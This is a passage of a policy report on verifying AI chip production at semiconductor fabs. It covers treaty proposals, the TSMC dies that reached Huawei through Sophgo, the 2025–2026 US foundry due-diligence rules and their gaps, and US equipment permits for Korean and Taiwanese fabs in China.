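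Inspectors would still have to visit fabs to confirm that they were making only other chips or had closed. A fab that had stopped making accelerators could start again with the same machines, and a satellite can show that a fab is running but not what is on its wafers. The halt clause has the same weakness. If the CTB halts AI chip production at a plant because it cannot monitor the plant, it also has no good way to check that this production has stopped, unless the plant stops making all other chips too.

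A ban would simplify some of the inspectors' work. They would no longer need to estimate yields or match output against a quota, because a single wafer of accelerators would be a violation. HBM makers would have far fewer legitimate customers, so a large order would stand out. But the definition of an AI chip would matter more. Under monitoring, inspectors can track a doubtful chip, but under a ban they would have to allow or forbid it. Companies would also have a strong incentive to design chips just outside the definition.

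Only closing the fabs would avoid the problem, but that would end production of most of the world's advanced electronics. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments also scrapped existing AI chips, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed to develop superintelligence. They rejected this option because they think monitoring can work with much less disruption.

### Other proposals from 2026

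Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three include fab inspections: the surveys by Wasil and colleagues, by Harack and colleagues, and by Scher and Thiergart. The MIRI draft is not among them, probably because it leaves its methods to an annex. Only the MIRI draft and a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap, would limit chip production.

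Koopmanschap and Barten would track every AI chip from the fab to a monitored site and halt any fab that inspectors could not track. They think this would work today because a hidden fab could not yet make leading AI chips. If dangerous AI came to need less computing power, smaller and cruder fabs would become a threat, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become impossible to find well before that. Their analysis leaves out politics, commercial objections and consumer graphics chips.

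*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deals directly with fabs but addresses the different problem of verifying that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. It concludes that no single technique is enough and recommends the strictest checks for the most critical chips. It also suggests neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect companies' secrets. A system for checking declared output could use both, although neither would count chips.

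Chip fabs have received less attention in the wider political debate. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, followed up on the letter with two recommendations that do not mention chip fabs: that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification.

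## How TSMC made AI chips that ended up with Huawei

The treaty proposals mostly guard against a fab or government that hides what it makes. But in one of the most serious known failures of US export controls on AI chips, TSMC hid nothing. It made two to three million accelerator dies for a customer in its records, and they ended up with Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC was not allowed to supply.

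### The order and the discovery

Huawei designs AI accelerators called Ascend. TSMC made the main die of the first one, the Ascend 910, from 2019 until September 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The United States had put Huawei on a restricted trade list in 2019, and the next year it extended the restrictions to chips made abroad with American technology. TSMC's equipment contains such technology, so the company had to stop making the die for Huawei.

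US rules issued in October 2022 and October 2023 also required a licence to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China. By 2023, TSMC faced two separate prohibitions, one based on whether the customer was Huawei and the other on whether the customer was in China and how powerful the chip was.

Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. In 2023 and 2024 Sophgo reportedly ordered large numbers of a 7nm die from TSMC. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that analyzes chips by taking them apart, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B.

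According to Reuters reports in the Taipei Times, a Taiwanese official said that TSMC learned on 11 October that chips made for a "specific customer" had reached Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to that customer, told the Taiwanese and US authorities, and began an investigation. Two other people then told Reuters that the customer was Sophgo and that its orders matched the die in the 910B.

Sophgo said on its website that it had complied with all laws and had never had a business relationship with Huawei, and that it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove this. The US government nevertheless put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei in January 2025, and issued a rule that made foundries check their customers and designs more closely.

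### Who vouches for what

Much of this account comes from anonymous sources, but TechInsights has said publicly that TSMC made dies it found in Huawei accelerators, and Sophgo was officially placed on the restricted list. TSMC has said only that it obeys the law, has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and is cooperating with the US Commerce Department. The claim about Huawei is consistent with the teardowns only if "supplied" means sold directly.

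The two unnamed people were the first to link the die to Sophgo's order. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China, has since made the accusation under his own name. In a letter of August 2026, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, he called Sophgo Huawei's "front company" and said that Huawei had obtained millions of dies through it. No court or regulator has published a matching finding.

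It is also unclear how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei, which Reuters could not establish in 2024. If Sophgo sold them to another intermediary, its denial could be literally true.

### How many dies, and how many wafers

The lower of the two main estimates comes from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It cites unnamed government officials, who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them.

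*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the higher estimate of 2.9 million dies, from about $500 million of 7nm wafers bought through Sophgo. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design, and that they had probably gone to Huawei. His figure is close enough to SemiAnalysis's that the two may share a source.

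CSIS gives the area of the die as 665.61 mm² and counts roughly 80 on a 300 mm wafer. The formula for dies per wafer agrees:

70,686 ⁄ 665.61 − 942.5 ⁄ √(2 × 665.61) ≈ 106.2 − 25.8 ≈ 80

Dividing the estimates by 80 dies per wafer gives the number of wafers if they count every die, but TSMC must have processed more wafers if they count only working dies. At the defect density that gives a 60% yield on an 800 mm² die, about 65% of these slightly smaller dies would be free of defects, or 52 per wafer.

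| Estimate | Origin | Wafers at 80 dies each | Wafers at 52 good dies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 million dies | Unnamed officials, through CSIS | 25,000 | 38,000 |
| 2.9 million dies | SemiAnalysis | 36,000 | 56,000 |

SemiAnalysis' $500 million works out at about $13,800 a wafer in the first case and $9,000 in the second. Industry estimates often put a 7nm wafer at around $10,000, which fits the second case better. Huawei could also have used dies with a few faulty sections switched off, so the true figure may lie in between.

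These estimates replaced a much smaller one. In October 2024, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of leading-edge wafers through Sophgo, Bitmain and other Chinese design firms, few compared with what SMIC was making for it. Six months later, SemiAnalysis wrote that TSMC had made the vast majority of the dies in Huawei's 910B and 910C accelerators. Specialists who follow these companies full time had underestimated the number of wafers several-fold and misjudged which foundry was the more important supplier.

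Huawei's 910C accelerator uses two dies, so CSIS calculated that 2 million dies would be enough for 1 million accelerators. Packaging spoiled about a quarter, according to its industry sources, which would leave about 750,000. For comparison, CSIS cites reports that Nvidia shipped 1 million of its H20 accelerators, a weaker model made for the Chinese market, to China in 2024.

### The 910C teardown

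A year after its first finding, TechInsights announced that it had opened several samples of the 910C and concluded that TSMC had made the logic dies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The samples also contained an older type of HBM and other parts from Samsung and SK Hynix.

This largely settled a disagreement about what TSMC had made. Tom's Hardware had argued in March 2025 that CSIS was mistaken, that the dies were the original Ascend 910 design, and that the 910B and 910C had nothing to do with TSMC. The teardown contradicts the last point. Epoch AI also describes the 910C as having two logic dies of about 665 mm², while Tom's Hardware said it had one. If Sophgo did order some of the older dies, which were smaller, TSMC would have needed fewer wafers to make the same number.

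The teardown does not show that TSMC was still supplying Huawei in 2025, since a stockpile is enough to explain what it found. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, wrote that Huawei was living off a "die bank" of TSMC dies, which they expected to run out by about the middle of 2026. They forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, using dies from both TSMC and SMIC. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. Either way, when TSMC stopped shipments in October 2024, Huawei already had enough dies to continue production for well over a year.

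Patel and Kourabi's team also believe that Huawei kept using shell companies to have TSMC make networking chips and a server processor, the latter on the more advanced 5nm process. In an earlier article, SemiAnalysis mentioned a rumour of another intermediary but said it could not verify it.

### An investigation without a public result

In April 2025 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that a settlement could cost TSMC $1 billion or more (carried by Claims Journal, 2025). Two unnamed people gave Reuters the figure, which they said was based on a rule that allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. The department declined to comment and had taken no public action. In such cases it usually sends the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and the basis for a penalty, and the company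 has 30 days to respond.

Eight days later SemiAnalysis wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion". No official source has confirmed this. SemiAnalysis' estimate of $500 million in wafers is exactly half the reported fine, so one figure may have come from the other, and they should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

TSMC had almost certainly not paid a $1 billion fine by early 2026. That February the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million for shipments to SMIC. A note from the law firm Fenwick, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), calls this the second-highest penalty in the bureau's history. The disk-drive maker Seagate had paid $300 million in 2023 for selling to Huawei, so if TSMC had paid a fine of that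 size, the Applied Materials penalty would have ranked third at best.

The maximum is also a poor guide to what TSMC might pay. Applied Materials paid the limit, twice the value of its shipments, while Seagate paid about 27% of the value. BIS (2026) announced in June that Bosch, the German engineering group, had agreed to pay $36 million for shipping about $72 million of sensors and similar parts to Huawei, or half the value. At those rates, the fine on $500 million of wafers would be $1 billion, about $136 million or $250 million. TSMC reported the matter to the US authorities itself, which might count in its favour, but only after TechInsights had made its discovery.

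No charge or penalty against TSMC appears to have become public by late November 2026, but the case may still be open. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments said about a different case that they do not usually comment on ongoing investigations.

### What TSMC could see when it took the order

TSMC had the chip's layout file, because it needed the file to make the masks. An engineer who searched the file for matrix circuits and the thousands of densely packed connections that HBM needs would probably have recognised an AI chip within hours. There is no public record of whether anyone at TSMC looked. Foundries ordinarily check a layout to make sure they can manufacture it, which doesn't require working out what the chip does.

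TSMC may have had an earlier design to compare Sophgo's with. If Tom's Hardware was right that Sophgo's order included the original Ascend 910 die, TSMC had made the same die directly for Huawei a few years earlier, and a search of its old files would have found a match. A redesigned die would have been harder to catch this way, though it might have reused some blocks from the old one.

The die's area was a simpler clue, which TSMC could learn without special analysis. At 665.61 mm², the die was nearly seven times the size of a typical phone processor and not far below the maximum a fab can print in one piece, about 850 mm². Some chips with other uses are as big, so size alone would justify questioning an order but not refusing it.

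The transistor count would have supported the same conclusion. Nvidia's A100 accelerator, which TSMC also makes on a 7nm process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 mm². At that density, Sophgo's die would have about 44 billion, well above 30 billion, one of the thresholds in later US rules.

Outsiders can estimate the chip's performance, which matters most under the export rules. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 of the 910C accelerators and performs 300,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 390 trillion for each accelerator's two dies individually. Multiplying by 16, as for Nvidia's H100, gives each die a score of about 6,250, roughly two-fifths of the H100's 15,824. Heim told Reuters that TSMC should not have made a chip of this design for any company based in China, especially given the risk of it reaching a restricted buyer such as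 Huawei.

If he is right, TSMC had enough information to refuse the order even without suspecting Huawei. The buyer was openly Chinese and the die was an AI accelerator, and that combination required a licence.

Sophgo's stated use would have been much weaker evidence, because the customer writes it. The Reuters reports do not include what Sophgo told TSMC. Moolenaar's committee and others say that, before the 2025 rule, intermediaries could misstate both a chip's specifications and its end user. But Sophgo could also have given a plausible commercial reason for ordering a large AI die. In August 2024 DSET, a Taiwanese research institute, reported that Sophgo's affiliate Bitmain wanted to challenge Nvidia and AMD in AI chips.

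There were some warning signs in Sophgo's ownership, though none pointed to Huawei. The company shared a co-founder, Micree Zhan, with Bitmain, according to a corporate registration database, and had written to an American regulator from a Bitmain email address. In 2021 Taiwanese prosecutors raided Bitmain's operations in Taiwan and accused two of its affiliates of illegally recruiting chip engineers. Four people pleaded guilty and paid fines. A careful compliance officer would have found a Chinese group with a record of breaking Taiwanese technology rules, and might have looked harder at Sophgo's designs.

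### Why a count of wafers would have shown nothing wrong

TSMC bought the blank wafers, processed them, shipped the dies to the customer named in the contract and presumably billed for them. Every quantity in its records could have been correct. An inspector applying the uranium formula to the fab would have found nothing missing, because the false entry was a name rather than a quantity.

The order was also tiny beside TSMC's total output. TSMC's annual capacity in 2025 was more than 17 million wafers, so even an order of 56,000 over two years, or 28,000 a year, would have put Sophgo's dies on only about one wafer in 600. Those 56,000 wafers would have filled about 2,200 lots. Gate monitors like those used at Votkinsk would have seen ordinary boxes leaving for a declared customer.

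A declaration broken down by product and customer would have revealed more. By SemiAnalysis' figures, Sophgo was ordering nearly 1.5 million accelerator dies a year, more than the number of H20s that Nvidia reportedly shipped to China in 2024. A little-known designer ordering that many dies should have had huge sales of its own. An inspector could have asked who was buying Sophgo's accelerators and where they were running.

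Memory records would have raised the same doubt. SemiAnalysis estimates that 13 million stacks of HBM are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight per chip and four per die. Sophgo would have needed between 11 and 12 million stacks to use 2.9 million dies. SemiAnalysis says that Samsung sold memory to Chinese customers that passed it on to Huawei, and CSIS also thinks that shell companies may have been involved. If those buyers had no connection with Sophgo, an agency holding both sets of records would have seen that Sophgo had millions of dies without any memory, and that the companies buying memory had no dies to use it with. TSMC had only the die records. It apparently shipped the dies unpackaged, so it did not have the packaging records either.

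In November 2026 the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, wrote that TSMC had widened its checks to cover customers' locations, parent companies, main shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes. The checks also apply to orders placed through affiliates or intermediaries outside China. Questions about packaging and shipping would probably have been the most useful to ask Sophgo, since it would have had to name a plant able to join its dies to HBM.

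Ownership checks can miss a customer that is independent of Huawei but buys dies for it. CSIS warned that the money might tempt an established design company that has a clean record and is on the US government's approved list. It also warned that Huawei might try the same approach at Samsung or Intel. Detecting such purchases would require comparing the company's orders with what it actually sold.

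## US rules on which chips a foundry may make, 2025 and 2026

Three months after TechInsights found a TSMC die in a Huawei accelerator, the US government told foundries to stop relying on an unvetted customer's description of its own chip. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. Foundries and packaging firms must treat nearly every advanced chip as a restricted data-centre chip until a suitable company attests that it is not one. The rule does not license fabs or limit their output.

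### Why the earlier warning sign failed

US export law restricts AI chips by performance. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the score that came to 15,824 for Nvidia's H100:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add operations a second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula doubles the speed because datasheets count a multiply-and-add as two operations. The strictest category of AI chip, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if they were not designed or marketed for data centres.

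A foundry cannot easily check these figures. According to the bureau, contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's layout file, and performance is hard to judge even from the file. The rules had therefore included a simpler warning sign, or "red flag", since October 2023. A foundry had to investigate if a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and HBM.

The bureau later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die just below that number and hire a packaging firm to build it into a more powerful product. The die that TSMC made for Sophgo had an estimated 44 billion transistors, so it would not have raised the red flag on its own.

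The 2025 rule relies on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors in the finished package, both of which are harder to misrepresent. The foundry knows which process it used and can determine the transistor count with the packaging firm.

### The presumption and three ways to rebut it

A foundry or packaging firm must presume that a logic chip it wants to ship belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres if the chip is made on a 16/14nm process or finer, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the wafer. The rule takes its definition of the 16/14nm node from a 2016 industry roadmap, so it depends less on the names foundries give their processes. Doubt about a chip therefore counts against shipping it, much as it would under the halt clause in MIRI's draft treaty.

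One way to rebut the presumption is to provide a datasheet or similar statement from the chip's designer showing that the chip's performance is below the limits. The bureau accepts this only from "approved" and "authorised" designers. Approved designers are on a list that US agencies have vetted. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country that export law puts in Group A:1 or A:5, most of which are US allies. They must not be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or have an ultimate parent company there. They must also give the foundry information to pass on to the bureau.

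Chip designers with authorised status originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer keeps the status only if it has applied, and only for 180 days from its application. A company that applied in the last week of December would lose the status in late June 2027 unless the bureau had approved it by then.

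The foundry itself can also rebut the presumption if it packages the chip outside Macau and the embargoed countries and attests that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry does not have to be vetted first, as there is no list of approved fabs (JD Supra, *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*).

Otherwise, an approved packaging firm can make the same attestation. The first list of approved firms had 24 names, including the chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and two of the largest independent packaging firms, Amkor and ASE.

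For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The rule gives no figure for 2028, so under a literal reading, a package with 33 billion transistors and no HBM would qualify in December 2027, fail in January 2028 and qualify again in January 2029. This is probably a drafting mistake. The closing paragraph of the January text probably contains another, because read literally it restricts packages with fewer than 30 billion transistors, the opposite of what the bureau's explanation describes.

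### How to count the transistors

The official count for a die is a multiplication:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

The count for a package is the total across its advanced logic dies. It excludes memory stacks and dies made on older processes.

The density is the most transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. Real chips pack some of their circuits less tightly, so the formula usually overstates the total. TSMC's 7nm process can fit about 91 million per square millimetre, by a common industry estimate. Nvidia's A100 has an area of 826 mm², so it would count as having 75 billion transistors, although it has 54 billion. The bureau accepts this because a chip that passes with an inflated count would also pass with the true one. In close cases, the company can use standard design-verification software to count the transistors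 in the layout file.

### A large phone processor

A 140 mm² phone processor made on a 3nm process that can fit about 220 million transistors per square millimetre would have an official count of 30.8 billion, just over the limit of 30 billion. If the layout averages 160 million per square millimetre, the true count is 22.4 billion, and the foundry or an approved packaging firm can attest that the chip is below the limit. In 2027 the limit would be 35 billion for chips without HBM, such as this one, so the layout would not matter.

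Nobody has to count transistors if the designer is Apple, Qualcomm or MediaTek. For example, if a processor's AI circuits perform 50 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, they score 50 × 8, or 400. Its graphics circuits might add another 100, for a total of 500. That is far below the threshold of 1,600, so a datasheet is enough.

The rule therefore puts a modest burden on ordinary phone chips if the foundry can use one of these routes. The bureau expected most designers to need no licence, because foundries earn the vast majority of their revenue from Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries.

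### An accelerator in ten pieces

The H100 has 80 billion transistors on a single 814 mm² die. A designer could divide the same circuits among ten dies of about 81 mm² and connect them in the package. Each die would be smaller than a typical phone processor, with 8 billion transistors and a TPP of 1,582. A foundry that tested each die honestly would find it below every performance limit in 3A090.a. A limit of 30 billion transistors per die would be even easier to avoid, since the designer would need only three dies of 27 billion each.

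Counting the transistors across the whole package catches both versions, because the total is still about 80 billion. It would be higher, since the dies would need extra circuits to communicate.

The foundry's records could not show whether small dies would be combined into a larger chip. Companies often split large chips simply because small dies have better yields. The evidence is at the packaging plant, so the rule requires a packaging company to attest to the package, unless the designer is trusted. If a customer will not say where its dies are going, nobody can make that attestation and the presumption stands.

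However, the count covers only the transistors in a single package. A designer could put three of the ten dies in each package, or 24 billion transistors per package, and join several packages on a circuit board. The links between packages would be slower, which would matter more for some AI work than for others.

A low transistor count also does not guarantee low performance. The H100 has a TPP of about 200 per billion transistors, so at the same ratio a chip with just under 30 billion would have a TPP of about 5,900, well over the 4,800 limit. Groq's first accelerator, which uses no HBM, already exceeds that limit with 26.8 billion transistors. Its advertised speed of 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second gives it a TPP of 6,000. The bureau's view that a chip below the transistor limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip therefore seems too confident. The attestation removes only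 the presumption, so a foundry that learned the real TPP would probably still need a licence where one applies, but the attestation gives it no reason to check.

### The changes of November 2026

When the bureau wrote the foundry rule, the new AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to ship the most powerful AI chips to almost any country. In May 2025 the government said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Its replacement, an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. It mostly concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad.

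According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the general licence requirement now covers only listed groups of countries and, in some cases, the United Arab Emirates. This alone would have weakened the foundry rule by letting restricted chips go to many countries without a licence. A new provision closes much of that gap. It requires a licence to send a 3A090.a chip to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorised (National Law Review, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for designers in countries such as Israel, which are outside Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 groups. These designers cannot become authorised, so they need to be approved already.

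The second change affects attestations. For some designers, it removes two of the ways to rebut the presumption, according to the National Law Review. It applies to designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which cover countries, including China, that concern the United States on various security grounds. It also applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

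| Who attests | What they attest to | Designers tied to the listed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised designer | Performance below the 3A090.a limits | Still available to those with the status |
| Foundry that packages the chip itself | Transistor count, and whether the package has HBM | Generally closed since November 2026 |
| Approved packaging firm | Transistor count, and whether the package has HBM | Generally closed since November 2026 |

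A second article in the National Law Review (2026) links these changes to Chinese companies that design their own chips and have foreign foundries make them. If the phone processor described above had a Chinese designer, the foundry could previously have counted 22.4 billion transistors and shipped it. A Chinese company can be neither approved nor authorised, so the chip would now apparently need a licence. A&O Shearman describes a general policy of refusing licences for shipments to China, with case-by-case review for some less powerful chips.

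The rule now depends more on who designed a chip than on what the chip can do. This is a blunt way to deal with false descriptions, and it would have stopped Sophgo's order whatever the die size. It would not stop a buyer whose paperwork showed a headquarters in Taiwan or Germany and no Chinese parent.

### Who attests and who checks

The foundry's reporting duties are the part of the rule closest to a declaration of output. Every quarter, a foundry that makes restricted or presumed-restricted chips for authorised designers must send the bureau each designer's name and address, the products and the quantity sold. Reports are due 30 days after the quarter ends, so the bureau may learn of a sale about four months after it happened. The reports do not include wafer starts or yields.

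Foundries also need not report sales to approved designers, a group that includes Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, which together design most of the world's accelerators. The bureau therefore cannot tell from the reports how many accelerators a foundry made. It chose to watch companies it knew less about, which makes sense for catching front companies but would not work for enforcing a limit on total production.

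Another US rule sets conditions on exports of accelerators to China. Under the conditions printed in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, and exporters must not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. To check the second condition, officials would need to know how a foundry divided its lines among customers, but the quarterly reports do not include this information.

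Each report includes a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. Foundries must check, for example, whether the company has no website, whether its order is too large for its size, whether a freight company is the final destination and whether it is paying more than the market price. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag. Foundries must also check whether the designer's email address lacks the company's own domain name. That question would have been relevant to Sophgo, which had once written to a regulator from a Bitmain address. The bureau expected the rule to add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or about 14 minutes per submission.

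The weakest part of the system is its trust in authorised designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that a customer's own statement about its chip was not enough, but an authorised designer's datasheet rebuts the presumption without anyone counting transistors. A front company in an eligible country could submit a false datasheet for a large accelerator, and the foundry would have to catch it with the form and its ordinary checks. CSIS raised the possibility that an approved designer could secretly buy dies for Huawei, and such a designer would not appear in the quarterly reports.

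The rule relies little on physical inspection. A company applying for approved status must agree to on-site reviews by US officials, and the committee that decides can consider whether it needs one before approval. The companies on the first lists did not have to apply, because US agencies chose them from public and government information, and the bureau promised them only "supplemental outreach". No inspector visits the fab to compare a wafer with its datasheet. The rule also does not provide for buying finished accelerators and opening them, which is how TechInsights found the TSMC die.

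The rule creates no new penalties. Foundries and packaging firms still face fines, and a wilful violation of export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison. The bureau can also suspend or revoke approved status. Losing it could hurt a designer with no fab more than a fine, because the designer would then need either authorised status or a licence for every restricted chip it ordered.

### What the industry objected to

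The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, sent the bureau detailed objections in March 2025. Its best argument was that a foundry shipping wafers to an approved packaging firm must already have the firm's attestation about the finished package, which does not exist yet. The firm can only describe what it plans to build. The association wanted to drop the requirement for these shipments. That would spare foundries some paperwork but remove their only evidence about the package. A second attestation after packaging would be better, because it would show whether the firm had followed its plan.

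The association also asked for an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they are unlikely to be used to train AI models. If the exemption applied to each die, an accelerator split into ten dies of 8 billion transistors each would qualify. The association also offered a narrower exemption that would not cover chips with HBM or connections between dies, which would close most of this gap.

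The association also asked for an exemption for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. Each customer usually receives a few hundred dies, so the association called the risk minimal and suggested exempting up to 600 dies or 10 wafers per run for each customer. However, 600 dies would make 60 of the ten-piece accelerators, and the association proposed no limit on the number of runs per customer. A yearly limit would make the exemption safer. The association's request to exempt the test chips that foundries make to check their own processes seems harmless, provided that the chips return to the foundry.

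The association pointed out that the rule did not make clear whether "dummy" transistors, which only keep the chip's surface even during manufacture, count toward the limit. This affects only chips close to the limit, but those are the chips for which a foundry would use the layout file instead of the simple formula, so the bureau would need to settle the question.

Finally, the association asked the bureau to treat wholly owned subsidiaries of approved American companies as approved, wherever they are, arguing that foreign packaging firms would otherwise take the business. The November 2026 rule makes this request more pressing for designers, because foundries must now check a designer's own location as well as its parent's. A California company's design subsidiary in Singapore could therefore lose the attestation routes.

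## US permits for Korean and Taiwanese fabs in China

The US foundry rule deals with one chip design at a time. The closest thing to a licence for a whole fab is probably a set of US permits for the equipment that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC bring into their plants in China. The United States has restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China since 2022, but until the end of 2025 these three companies could import it without a licence for each shipment.

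The permits came from the Validated End-User programme, which began in 2007 and covers approved buyers in China and India. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Validated End-User Program FAQs*, the programme was meant to make civilian high-technology trade easier.

### What a plant had to accept

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires applicants to describe their ownership and any ties to governments or armed forces, and to list the items they want, with technical specifications and intended uses. A committee of officials from several departments, including Defense and Energy, decides on each application. The bureau then publishes each approved plant's address and the items it may receive.

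Under the regulation, which the Bureau of Industry and Security has on its website, the permit comes with these conditions:

- The plant may use the equipment only at its own site or one it controls, and may not move it to an unlisted site, even one belonging to the same company.
- Equipment imported into China under the programme must serve civil purposes only.
- The plant should record the quantity, value, location and export classification of what it receives, and what becomes of it.
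- Companies that ship to the plant from outside the United States must report the quantity and value of those items by 15 February each year, for the previous calendar year.
- The plant must agree in writing to on-site reviews by US officials.

A machine that arrived in early January might therefore not appear in a report for more than 13 months. The regulation describes the reviews as covering certifications and shipping records, so they are mainly useful for confirming that the equipment is where the owner said it would be. An official inside the plant could presumably see whether it was making the right general kind of chip, but the regulation doesn't require the owner to show how many wafers the plant started or what chips were on them.

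The list of eligible items restricts what the plant may make, but only broadly. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* widened the permits for Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi. Xi'an could receive any item under US export controls that it needed to make NAND, the memory that stores data when the power is off, except EUV machines and their parts. Wuxi had the same terms for DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers. HBM, the memory used in AI accelerators, is also made from DRAM dies, so the Wuxi permit did not distinguish it from memory for laptops.

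The bureau asks data centres far more about their output than it asks fabs. Since 2024 the programme has had a version for data centres outside the United States. Their operators must explain how much computing power each use needs, and some must also list their current and potential customers, neither of which is required of a fab applying for the ordinary status.

### China's consent to American visits

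American officials needed the Chinese government's consent to visit a plant, as well as the owner's. The programme began without a specific agreement with China on these visits. In 2008 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended that the Commerce Department suspend the programme in China until it had such an agreement and procedures for the visits. Commerce replied that it already had procedures, but GAO found that they were still drafts.

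In the meantime, Commerce tried to use a 2004 understanding with China on visits to buyers of American goods. According to FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program*, this obliged approved plants to obtain an official statement for their shipments, paperwork of the kind the programme was supposed to remove. The programme also did not require officials to verify a shipment after it arrived, as eWeek's *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program* reported, although that check applied to licensed exports.

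The programme nearly collapsed at the end of 2008. China Business Review credits its revival to China's commerce ministry, which agreed early in 2009 to allow site visits. The bureau then approved another Chinese company. The bureau's FAQs mention visits to approved plants between 2007 and 2010, but give no number.

The first approvals also show that a judgement about a buyer may not hold up over time. Barnes Richardson's *BIS Announces Approval of Five Chinese Companies for VEU Program* (2007) lists SMIC and the Chinese arm of Applied Materials among the first five companies approved. In 2026, Applied Materials was fined for shipments to SMIC.

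### From an open-ended permit to a yearly one

The status had no expiry date, but the US government could amend or revoke it at any time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), issued on 29 August, removed Samsung's Xi'an plant, SK Hynix's Wuxi plant and a NAND plant in Dalian from the list, effective 31 December. The Dalian plant was still listed under Intel's name, although SK Hynix had completed its purchase earlier that year.

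Commerce called the exemptions a "Biden-era loophole". The Biden administration had widened both Korean companies' permits, but the programme was 18 years old by then and both companies had been on the list since at least 2013. The bureau expected the change to produce 1,000 more licence applications a year, each taking about half an hour. That estimate covers the time spent on forms but not any time a plant might spend waiting for an answer.

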